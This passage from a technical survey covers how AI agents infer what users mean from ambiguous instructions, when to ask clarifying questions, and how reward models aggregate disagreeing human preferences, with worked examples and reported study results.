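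Compared with taking the advice literally, inference raised the average reward by 0.42 for instructions but lowered it by 0.07 for descriptions. In the speaker model, people care only about the listener's results, so the model predicts that they will exaggerate if this leads to better choices, for example by saying that spots are worth 2 points when they are worth 1. But people almost always chose true descriptions, so the listener was allowing for exaggerations that rarely occurred.

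Overestimating the horizon can do more harm. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) simulated speakers who thought only about the present patch and listeners who assumed horizons of up to 10. Suppose the speaker says to take the solid green mushroom because it is the best of the three in view. A listener who thinks the advice covers ten patches looks for preferences that would make it good advice in all of them, and so draws conclusions about mushrooms the speaker never considered. In the simulation, such listeners did worse than a literal one. Listeners who inferred the horizon avoided this problem but drew more cautious conclusions.

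In the experiment with people, by contrast, the listener that assumed a horizon of 4 still beat the literal one, by 0.91 to 0.79. Only about a third of that advice was for a single patch, so the assumption was badly wrong less often than in the simulation. The listeners in the experiment also expected speakers to choose their words less precisely, so they drew weaker inferences from them. A listener that overestimates the horizon is therefore most at risk when its users mainly want to get one thing done.

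### Using a demonstration to interpret "stay away"

The flight and mushroom studies used only language as evidence. If the user also demonstrates the task, the demonstration may resolve ambiguity in the instruction. *Masked IRL* combines instructions and demonstrations for a robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The user guides the arm along a path and says "stay away". The instruction doesn't specify what to stay away from, and the path alone doesn't show which of its features matter.

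A language model first compares the demonstrated path with the shortest path between the same two points. A user who didn't care about anything in the room would have little reason to take a detour, so the difference between the paths is a clue to what she wanted. If the demonstration curves around the laptop, the model can rewrite the instruction as "stay away from the laptop". If several readings fit, it should return all of them, and each becomes a training example.

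The robot represents the scene as 19 numbers, such as the coordinates of the mug and laptop. A language model then produces a *relevance mask*, which marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0) to the clarified instruction. For "stay away from the laptop", only the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop should matter.

The reward model then trains on the demonstrations with an extra penalty:

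L = L_IRL + λ · L_mask

L_mask = average of Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · | r(s with number j disturbed) − r(s) |

L_IRL is the usual inverse reinforcement learning loss. In the penalty, s is the description of the scene, mⱼ is the mask's value for number j, and λ sets the strength. Only numbers that the mask marks as irrelevant can add to the penalty. Suppose the mask marks the person's position as irrelevant, but a random change to it moves the reward from 3.0 to 3.4. This adds 0.4 to the penalty, and training pushes the reward to depend less on where the person is.

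A simpler method is to delete the irrelevant numbers. In the experiments, deletion worked poorly when a language model produced the masks, because the reward model could not recover a number that the mask had wrongly removed. With the penalty, the reward model can still use that number if the demonstrations strongly support doing so.

In simulation with clear instructions, the earlier method of Fu and colleagues, which uses the instruction only as an input to the reward model, needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well. The researchers also collected 1,200 demonstrations on a real arm and used the learned rewards to choose among recorded paths. The gap between the chosen paths and the best available ones was 44.8% smaller than with the earlier method, or 59.4% smaller when the masks were perfect.

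To make instructions ambiguous, the researchers left out either the object ("stay close") or the relation ("table"). The rewritten instructions included the correct one 76.4% of the time. Rewriting also raised the masks' F1 score from 0.670 with ambiguous instructions to 0.783, compared with 0.882 for clear ones. On preferences not in the original training data, the learned reward with rewritten instructions identified the better of two paths 21.4% more often than the earlier method did with ambiguous ones.

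That last comparison somewhat favours *Masked IRL*. The researchers ran the rewriting step five times and trained on the most accurate set, which a user could not identify without the correct answers. Each preference also concerned a single object, so the language model had to supply only one missing detail.

The method also discards most of its uncertainty early. The language model nearly always returned only one reading per instruction (1.12 on average), and in almost a quarter of cases its output did not include the correct one. The reward model then learns from the rewritten instruction as if the user had said it.

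Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, keep track of the uncertainty for longer. Their system learns from a driver who nudges the steering wheel of a semi-autonomous car and comments at the same time. They consider it infeasible to model everything a person might say. Instead, a language model estimates which weights of the reward the comment concerns, how much each should change, and how confident it is. If the system had only the comment to go on, their assumptions would give

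new weight = old weight + μ · v_old / (v_old + v_words)

Here μ is the proposed change, v_old is the system's uncertainty about the old weight, and v_words is its uncertainty about the interpretation. Suppose μ is −2 and v_old is 1. For "stay away from the cones", v_words might be 0.25, so the weight on being near cones would fall by 1.6. For "stay away" alone, v_words might be 4, so the weight would fall by only 0.4. The nudge supplies further evidence. In simulated driving and robot manipulation, this method reduced the error in the learned reward by over 70% compared with using physical corrections alone or combining them with language by simpler rules.

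The language model's confidence is still an estimate, and if it assigns high confidence to a wrong reading, the update will be large and wrong. Another approach uses a language model as the speaker model. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan and Mansinghka (2024) use a language model to estimate how likely a person with a particular plan would be to give the instruction. Their assistant combines this estimate with evidence from the person's actions, then picks the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals she might have. It beat language models that followed the instructions literally, and its inferences closely matched those of human raters. *Where and What* (2026) uses similar reasoning to recommend products, with a language model estimating what a shopper would say if she wanted each item.

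*PragReST* (2026) trains a language model to reason this way itself, by considering what else the speaker could have said, and finds that the model shifts from literal towards intended readings. Researchers then don't need to list possible utterances or write a formula for the speaker. However, the assumptions about speakers are inside the network, where they are harder to examine than a value of α or H.

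### When the model of the speaker is wrong

A wrong speaker model can make the agent confident in the wrong reward. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate this with a robot that watches a person walk and tries to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. The pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, someone who is simply going somewhere is equally likely to choose either, while someone who wants to teach the robot that grass is allowed will always walk on it.

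Suppose the person takes the pavement, and the robot initially thought grass was equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. If it assumes that she is just walking, the probability that grass is forbidden rises to 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 67%. If it assumes that she is teaching, the probability rises to 100%, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. When grass is allowed and she is just walking, she will take the pavement half the time, and each time a robot that assumes she is teaching will wrongly become certain that grass is forbidden.

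Milli and Dragan prove that when a person and a robot share the same goal, a robot that wrongly assumes the person is teaching never does better than one that wrongly assumes she is just doing the task. The robot that assumes no teaching is by definition the best match for a person who isn't teaching, so a robot that assumes teaching does at best equally well with her. If she starts to teach, she chooses actions that help the robot that assumes no teaching at least as much as her earlier actions did.

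They then used data from 60 people who had walked through small grids, some for their own points and some also to teach another person. As predicted, it was worse to assume teaching when there was none than to make the opposite mistake. But the robot that assumed no teaching also did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't significant. This is partly because the teaching model was the better description for only 70% of those people. In simulation, this mixture lowered the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching to 90%, too small a drop to explain the whole result.

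These people communicated only by walking. Someone who gives an instruction is certainly trying to communicate, so taking her literally is less obviously safe. In the mushroom experiment, the literal listener did worst. The agent doesn't know what the speaker was trying to get across. For example, she might have meant to say which flight to book today or which airline to book in future.

A more accurate model of people doesn't always lead to better inferences about their rewards. When Milli and Dragan gave their robot a mixed model that predicted people's behaviour much better, the robot was no better at identifying the reward. They also construct an example with two possible rewards and three possible actions, in which one model reproduces the observed frequencies exactly and another gets some of them backwards. By their definitions, the accurate model gives the true rewards a joint probability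 of 0.125, while the inaccurate one gives them 0.148. The robot starts by assuming the rewards are equally common, although one occurs twice as often in the data, and the inaccurate model's error happens to correct for this. An agent therefore needs realistic starting probabilities as well as a realistic model of the speaker.

How much a small error in the model of a person distorts the inferred reward depends on the error's form. Hong and Bhatia (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it is possible to construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so better models should help. Skalse and Abate (2024) expect every practical model of behaviour to be somewhat wrong. In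 *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they work out how far people can depart from the standard models before the inferences fail.

*Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that using the wrong model of a person impaired reward inference far more than the person's irrational behaviour did. One simulated person was short-sighted and walked to a nearby reward because she couldn't see a better one further away. A robot that assumed she had seen both concluded that the nearby reward must be nearly as good.

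The shop owner's instruction raises the same problem in words. She didn't mention double charges because she hadn't thought about them. A pragmatic listener might assume she had, and conclude from her silence that she doesn't mind them, since otherwise she would have asked for a retry that never charges twice. Inverse reward design treats her silence as uninformative, because the situation she pictured didn't include a payment that had already gone through. So the agent also has to infer what the user was thinking about. Neither FlightPref nor the mushroom experiment tested this, because the speakers in both could see every feature that mattered.

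Learning from tasks where the reward is known reduces the need for assumptions about people. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on such tasks and training a model to predict the reward directly from the behaviour. On FlightPref, which contains data of this kind, direct prediction did worse than reasoning about the speaker, although a few thousand utterances may have been too few for a fair test. The larger difficulty is that researchers usually know the reward because they assigned it, and people who have been told to like JetBlue may talk about it differently from people who actually like it.

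## Training agents to ask, or to answer several readings

Sometimes only the user knows what an instruction leaves out. A user who asks for a shorter report may want one page or just less padding. If her words and past behaviour fit both readings, the agent can't infer which she means, but she can tell it in a few seconds. An agent should therefore ask when the answer is worth more than the trouble of giving it, and developers can train a language model to do this by rewarding useful questions.

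### What a question is worth

The best single response to "make this report shorter" was the trimmed version, with an expected value of 4.4. An agent that knows the intent can give the one-page version to the 60% of users who want it and the trimmed version to the other 40%, for an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. Asking therefore pays if it costs the user less than 4.8. Pranav M R and colleagues give the general formula for the value of asking question a after conversation h:

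V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E[ U(y) | h, a, o ] ] − max_y E[ U(y) | h ]

Here o is the user's answer, y is the outcome the agent produces, and U(y) is the utility of that outcome. The first term is the value of the best outcome after the agent hears the answer, averaged over possible answers. The second is the value of the best outcome if the agent doesn't ask.

An answer is valuable only if it could change what the agent does. If 95% of users wanted one page, an agent that guessed would average 9.25 and one that knew would average 9.9, so asking would raise the average by only 0.65. A question about the user's favourite font might remove more uncertainty without improving the result at all. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to agents that ask whichever question most reduces their uncertainty.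 Its system, REVOIR, uses a language model to propose possible intents and simulate the user's answer under each. It asks only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty for asking. On ambiguous factual questions, two methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

Sometimes it is better to guess and let the user object. Suppose the agent sends the one-page version first, and a wrong draft does no harm because the user still has the original. Only 40% of users then have to correct the draft, whereas all of them would have had to answer a question. Guessing is better unless correcting a draft takes more than 2.5 times as much effort as answering a question. REVOIR takes into account that users can correct a wrong guess, and in one experiment it asked less when simulated users could do so.

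REVOIR needs no training, but it has to run its simulations before every decision. Training can instead teach a model to ask questions, though this doesn't always work better. In simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' hidden preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained to ask satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

### Rewarding the final result

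The most direct training method rewards the result of the whole conversation. Pranav M R and colleagues start with a detailed description of a photograph, hide between 1 and 15 of its details, and rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. A simulated user who knows the full description answers the assistant's questions. The assistant then writes a description for an image generator, and its reward is the share of hidden details it recovered. It attempts each request 32 times, and training reinforces the attempts that scored above average.

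When the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. When it couldn't ask, it recovered 14.8% before and 13.6% after, so it had learned to ask rather than to guess. It had not learned when to stop asking, because it never made that decision during training. When the researchers let trained assistants decide, the assistants tended to stop too early, and their recovery rate was 7 to 13 percentage points lower.

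### CIGAsk: what to ask and when to ask it

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* introduces CIGAsk, which has a separate reward for each of these skills. In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. The model can ask up to three questions before it answers. GPT-4o plays the user and has access to the intended year.

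CIGAsk rewards each question according to how much the reply helps a fixed copy of the model to predict the correct final answer y*:

IG = log P_ref(y* | conversation with the reply) − log P_ref(y* | conversation without the reply)

Suppose the copy gives the correct figure a probability of 0.2 without the reply and 0.8 after the user replies that she means 2019. The gain is log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39, which CIGAsk multiplies by 0.3 to give the question a reward of 0.42. A vague request for more context gets almost no reward, because the user only repeats herself. The copy stays fixed so that the reward for a question doesn't change as the model trains. When the researchers let the current model score its own questions, its F1 score for word overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

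This reward can't encourage a model to start asking, because an attempt without a question has nothing to score. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus at the end of each attempt:

| Query | Model asks | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The reward is 0.6 lower when the model fails to ask about an ambiguous query than when it asks, but a needless question lowers it by only 0.3, which tilts the model towards asking. Further experiments removed each part in turn and tested the model on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text.

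| Version | Asks about ambiguous queries | Asks about clear queries | F1 score after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.768 |
| No bonus | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.733 |
| No information gain | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.700 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.657 |

The bonus mainly affects how often the model asks, and the information gain makes its questions more useful, though each row comes from a single training run. The full version also asks many needless questions. Only 16% of PACIFIC's queries are ambiguous, and at that rate about three in five of the queries the model asks about are already clear. This depends on the underlying model. Trained with the same method, Google's Gemma-2-9B asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of clear ones.

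### Information about the whole goal

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar reward on τ-bench, where an agent handles retail and airline requests with software tools. They add a small second model, the clarifier, which can question the simulated customer after the agent uses a tool. The clarifier's reward is how much the exchange raises the log-probability of the customer's complete goal, averaged over the words that describe it. The reward is zero if the clarifier asks nothing, and it can be negative if an irrelevant exchange makes the goal less probable. Training therefore requires the true goal of every task but no labels for ambiguity.

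A clarifier can exploit this reward if the simulated customer is too forthcoming, because any generic question will then reveal the goal. Deng and colleagues trained with a stricter simulated customer that gives information only in reply to specific, relevant questions.

The trained clarifier raised the success rates of five agents by an average of 3.7 percentage points (the figures for the individual agents imply 3.4) and added 0.3 steps per task. One agent completed 15.4% of tasks with vague instructions, 17.8% with the clarifier's help, and 18.0% when it had the full goal from the start. The clarifier's questions gave this agent nearly all the benefit of clear instructions, but most of its failures had other causes.

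### Relevance and answerability

Missing information matters more in software bug reports. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) found that removing details from such reports cut a coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Running the agent to test every set of questions would make training too slow, so they reward four properties of the questions themselves:

r = ¼ · (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance)

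The first three are the share of questions that don't ask for something already in the report, the share that aren't generic or repetitive, and the share that the original full report answers. Relevance is the average weight of the kinds of information the questions ask for, where each weight reflects how strongly that kind predicted the agent's success in 700 trials. Information about the error has a weight of 0.340, while references to outside documents have a weight of 0.065. A set of questions that fails an early check earns nothing, so the model can't gain answerability points by asking for facts it already has.

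The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters, CLARITI, on this reward and compared it with GPT-5 on 250 incomplete reports.

| Source of questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, but the agent sees the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI and GPT-5 differed by three tasks, a roughly equal result that CLARITI reached with 41% fewer questions. Of CLARITI's questions, 26.4% were about errors, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's.

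Training without the relevance reward lowered success to 32.0%, and training without the answerability reward lowered it to 24.4%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute the larger drop to unanswerable questions cluttering the agent's context. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%, which seems too little to explain a 12-point loss in success. A question also counted as answerable only if the original report contained the answer, and a real user might know more or less than the report says.

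### Robots that ask

A robot may have to explore before it knows what to ask. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, study this with a task called Ask-to-Act. In a simulated home, a user asks for "the cup" but wants one particular cup out of several. At each step the robot receives

r = r₁ · [task completed] + r₂ · [subgoal reached] + r₃ · [useful question] − r₄ · [question over budget] − r₅

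where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 otherwise, and r₅ is a small cost per step. A language model determines the subgoals and the useful questions. It has a text description of the whole home and knows which cup the user wants, so it can work out which questions would identify it. If all the cups are on one table, asking whether the user wants the red one is useful, but asking whether it is on the table is not.

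The trained robot succeeded in 89.8% of tasks in new scenes and in 65.2% of harder tasks that required more questions. With rewards for subgoals but not for questions, these rates fell to 34.9% and 16.5%. With a reward for success alone, the robot never succeeded. An untrained robot probably almost never delivers the right cup, so it has few if any successes to learn from, whereas the image assistant earned partial credit for every recovered detail.

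The robot asked 2.6 times as many questions as necessary in new scenes. They were also easy to answer, because each was a yes-or-no question about an object's appearance, location or size.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a robot that has already watched a person do the task. She carries a coffee cup across a table and always keeps it upright, but her distance from a laptop varies. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on the cup. Their model of her demonstrations separates these explanations:

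P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp( Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ) )

For each feature i, φᵢ(τ) is its total along path τ, θᵢ is how much she cares about it, and βᵢ is how consistently she attended to it. If βᵢ is zero, θᵢ has no effect on what she does, so her demonstrations can't reveal it.

The method, ASQ, first uses a language model to exclude features that don't matter for the task. It then looks for features that vary as much in the user's demonstrations as in simulated demonstrations that ignore them. The robot tells the user which feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. When learning, it assumes that the user paid attention to that feature in the new demonstrations but not in the old ones.

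In simulation, ASQ generally recovered the reward faster than asking about random features. Twelve people then taught a real robot arm. Their extra demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale when the robot named the feature. The reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed people what it had learned. These differences were no longer significant when the researchers applied the same assumption about attention to all three groups, so much of the benefit came from knowing what the new demonstrations were about. The researchers had also told participants every objective in advance, and the robot always named the right feature, so the study tested how people respond to a good question but not whether the robot could find one.

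*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same diagnosis to choose which behaviours a person should compare. If the diagnosis is wrong, the comparisons will be about the wrong features.

### Answering several readings at once

An agent can also answer each reading instead of asking. If it sends both versions of the report, each user can take the one she wants, so the value is again 9.2, minus the effort of looking at two versions. In *Reasoning About Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) train a language model to list up to five interpretations of a request, each with its own answer. In one example, a passage mentions Hilary Duff's husband and son, and the user asks, "What is his name?" The model should give both names and explain which is which.

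The reward depends on how many correct answers the dataset lists:

- Ambiguous request: recall = correct answers found / all correct answers
- Clear request: precision = correct answers found / all answers given

If the model names the husband, the son and a third man, it gets full recall on the ambiguous question. If the user had asked for the son's name, the same three answers would have a precision of only 1/3. Training requires the correct answers but not written interpretations, which are expensive to collect.

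The trained model found every valid answer to 74.1% of ambiguous database requests, compared with 66.4% for the same model trained to imitate correct answers. On a second database benchmark, which neither had trained on, the figures were 49.1% and 21.9%. The approach worked less well for questions about a passage, like the one about Hilary Duff. The model covered every reading of 61.0% of the ambiguous questions, but only 40.7% of its answers to the clear ones were correct, largely because it kept offering unnecessary alternatives.

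Saparina and Lapata also report that their model's answers scored 83.0 for similarity to the correct answers, compared with 75.1 for ACT, a method that asks a clarifying question first. The two methods used different underlying models, and the score does not account for the effort of reading several answers.

Giving an answer for each reading works only when there are few readings and the user can choose between them before the agent does anything irreversible. If ten details of a breakfast picture are unspecified and each has two options, there are 1,024 possible pictures. An agent can show a user two drafts, but it can't carry out both readings of an instruction if one means deleting a file and the other means keeping it.

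### Cooperative users and annotators' labels

Most of these methods train or test agents with simulated users who know exactly what they want and answer when asked, but real people are less helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns as a user were short, compared with 15.3% of people's, and that simulated users packed more specific information into each turn. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users were polite in 39.2% of turns and human users in 19.9%. An agent trained with such simulated users may overestimate how much asking a question will help.

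CIGAsk's results depended heavily on the simulated user's replies. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with a much smaller simulator, only one of the eight replies they checked matched the user's intent, and the trained model asked about 46.2% of ambiguous queries instead of 87.3%. But making simulated users more realistic doesn't necessarily help. Pranav M R and colleagues trained one assistant with simulated users who could lose patience and stop answering, and another with patient users. The first did no better with impatient users than the second.

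Their study with 76 people is the best evidence that training with simulated users can carry over to real ones. Participants wrote their own requests and could stop answering at any time. Their images matched the target significantly better with the trained assistant than with the untrained one, and took fewer questions and less time. But participants had seen the target image, so they could answer almost any question about it. The shop owner, however, hadn't thought of double charges, so a general request for more details would not have brought them up.

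CIGAsk's bonus and the choice between recall and precision also depend on labels. If annotators overlook a reading, training penalises the model for identifying it. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* warns that the resulting model may work better for some groups of users than for others because they phrase things differently. Labelling standards also differ between datasets. After training on PACIFIC, the model asked about only 9.4% of a sample from Natural Questions, a collection of general-knowledge questions, and the paper treats this as appropriate restraint. Yet 79% of the queries in AmbigNQ, which is derived from Natural Questions, are labelled ambiguous. The samples differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a model learns its annotators' threshold for when a question is worth asking.

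## When one prompt stands for different wishes

An agent can find out what one user wants by asking, but a reward model usually has to score a response without asking, even though many people may have typed the same prompt with different wishes in mind. It can give the response one score that averages over those wishes, or a range of scores that reflects the disagreement. It can also use extra information about the user to score the response for her alone. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback produces a single score, which can differ from expected utility, as it did for the shortened report.

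### How comparisons add up

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's judgments but isn't given to the reward model. This includes the standard an annotator had in mind, a lapse of attention and, when developers pool comparisons anonymously, the annotator's identity. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on the customers' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly better for most students and much worse for those who need the money.

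For example, suppose 20% of users gain a lot from information about grants, and 80% gain a little from other content.

| Content | Utility for 80% of users | Utility for 20% of users | Expected utility | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: grants | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 20% |
| B: other advice | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |

Expected utility favours A, but a reward model fitted to the comparisons scores B higher by ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39 points. It would do the same if A were worth 1,000 to the minority, or only 1, in which case B would be better on average. The comparisons are identical in all three cases, so no algorithm could use them to tell the cases apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for any method that learns a single ranking from comparisons alone, there is some population for which that ranking differs from the ranking by expected utility. Random errors in people's choices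 don't fix the problem in this example. If everyone chose with the probabilities of the Bradley-Terry model, B would still win about 58% of the time, because even a very strong preference counts for at most one vote.

With more than two options, the learned scores follow a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An option's *Borda count* is the average probability that it wins a comparison with another option. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks options by Borda count, given unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a separate score for each option. The proof looks at the point where fitting stops, because changing a score no longer reduces the loss. For each option a, this requires

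Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c p(a, c)

where r is the learned score, p(a, c) is the share of people who prefer a to c, and every option ties with itself. The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for a, and the right side is the number it actually gets. Since all options face the same competition, a higher score always means more predicted wins. The option with more actual wins must therefore have the higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, long before anyone applied it to language models.

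The result has odd consequences for "make this report shorter". The one-page version won the direct comparison because 60% of users wanted one page and 40% wanted only the padding removed. Suppose annotators also compare both versions with the unchanged report, which the first group likes least and the second group prefers to the one-page version.

| Draft | Beats one-page | Beats trimmed | Beats unchanged | Average |
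|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-page | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Trimmed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Unchanged | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The trimmed version now comes first, although 60% of people still prefer the one-page version to it. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favours broad acceptability over strong support, which critics say gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones. Here it agrees with expected utility only because someone included the unchanged report. If the set also contained three near-copies of the one-page draft, and people split evenly between copies, that draft would lead again by 54% to 52%. Language models often produce such near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but a designer still has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as close.

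Annotators could also change the result by lying. If everyone who wanted one page claimed to prefer the unchanged report to the trimmed one, the trimmed version's average would drop from 70% to 40%, and the one-page version would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators who understand the rule have an incentive to do this.

Other ways of processing the same votes give different winners. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace each split vote with the majority's verdict before training. Doing so ranks options by how many majority contests they win (Copeland's rule). The one-page version then comes first because it wins both of its contests. *Differential Voting* (2026) tests training losses designed to approximate Copeland's rule and another voting rule, so a developer can choose the rule by choosing the loss. *Nash learning from human feedback* doesn't give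 each option a single score. It trains a policy that no other policy beats on average in direct comparisons, which here would also produce the one-page version every time. None of these methods recovers how strongly people feel about the options.

### The case for a single score

For many prompts, the averaging does little damage. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches expected utility if hidden context affects every option independently and to the same degree, as ordinary carelessness might. The averaging causes problems when people disagree much more about some options than about others, as they do about the grant.

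A single score can also preserve what everyone agrees on. If each person prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome has the higher Borda count. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) builds on this to learn from crowds whose members otherwise want different things. The guarantee depends on each outcome having its own score. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simpler reward model, which scores a response by a weighted sum of fixed features, can rank a response below one that every annotator liked less. This can happen because the same weights have to fit all the comparisons, and the best overall fit may get a unanimous comparison wrong.

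Borda count is equivalent to converting each person's utilities to percentiles among her own options and averaging those percentiles, so nobody gains influence by having stronger preferences. That is unfair to the student who needs the grant, but it may also be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

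Which response wins a comparison often matters less than the result suggests, because more than one may be acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examined 107 prompts with three annotators each and found that 79.4% had more than one response that at least two annotators accepted. Broad acceptability is a reasonable standard for such prompts. However, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward model scores matched human ratings less closely for responses people disagreed about.

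### Scoring the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. The simplest version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and trains on ordinary comparisons by assuming that

P(a preferred to b) = Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If a leads by one point, it should win 92% of comparisons when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2. A wide distribution therefore explains why people split over a response whose average score is high. The spread represents disagreement, so more data won't make it disappear.

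The researchers measure hidden context across a whole dataset with r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses rather than from the spread of each response's scores. They tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model's input didn't indicate which standard applied. The table also shows results for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. Its jailbreak rate is how often it scored a harmful response above a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots.

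| Training data | r² | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 0.53 | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The drop to 0.53 showed that the mixed data contained a disagreement that no labels marked. But a developer would need something to compare the number with, because a second version of the method, which predicts the probability of each of several score levels, gave 0.53 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.41 for the mixture.

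The researchers then scored each response by a pessimistic estimate, the first percentile of its distribution. A response that is helpful but harmful has a high mean and a wide spread, so its pessimistic score is low. Pessimistic scoring cut the second version's jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% and left its accuracy on helpfulness at 66.2%. The first version's jailbreak rate fell less, from 30.5% to 20.3%, and it lost two points of accuracy. Without pessimistic scoring, both versions did worse than the ordinary reward model.

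Pessimism suits jailbreaks because one of the two standards should act as a veto, but it would make things worse for the student. Even if a model somehow learned the true utilities in the grant example, it would give A a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, and B a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Their first percentiles are about −7.3 and −0.1, so a pessimistic reward chooses B. Such a reward treats content that a minority badly needs the same way as content that a minority finds harmful.

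The model also cannot learn those utilities from comparisons. For example, doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves every predicted choice the same. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses coarse quality ratings to determine the distributions, which requires more from annotators than choosing between two responses.

A normal distribution also has only one peak. If half of the annotators rate a response 0 out of 4 and the other half rate it 4, the peak falls at 2, a rating nobody gave. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing the distribution's shape in advance by using a technique from image generators. They add random noise to a real rating and train a small network to predict the noise, based on a language model's internal summary of the prompt and response. To score a new response, the network starts with pure noise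 and removes it in ten steps, producing one possible reward. Repeating this 32 times gives a distribution that can have any number of peaks.

Wang and colleagues checked the predicted distributions against responses that several people had rated from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, about 24% of the responses had received both low and high ratings. The predicted helpfulness ratings would have to shift by an average of 0.80 points to match the human ones, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same distribution for every response. For correctness the figures were 0.85 and 1.02, but the baseline was slightly closer on two other measures. The researchers didn't compare the model with a normal distribution fitted to each response, so we can't tell from this test whether the extra peaks helped. The model produced separate peaks for 63.2% of the responses that divided people most sharply,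 but also for 37.6% of those on which ratings differed by at most one point.

This version of the model learned from ratings. Another learned from comparisons, using target scores that the researchers had to make up with a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so it has no evidence of how strongly anyone felt. The distributions still helped identify doubtful verdicts. When the ratings-based model skipped the 30% of helpfulness comparisons it was least sure about, its accuracy on the rest was 88.1%, compared with 80.8% on the full set. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean, a milder form of pessimism, improved its choices by less than half a percentage point. For ordinary reinforcement learning, the researchers average the samples into a single number, so the policy never receives the information about disagreement.

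Even a perfectly accurate distribution wouldn't show which peak the current user belongs to. *MiCRo* (2025) begins to address this by learning a reward function for each hidden group of people and using the prompt to estimate how much weight each function should get. This helps only to the extent that the prompt's wording contains clues about who wrote it.

### Judging within a context

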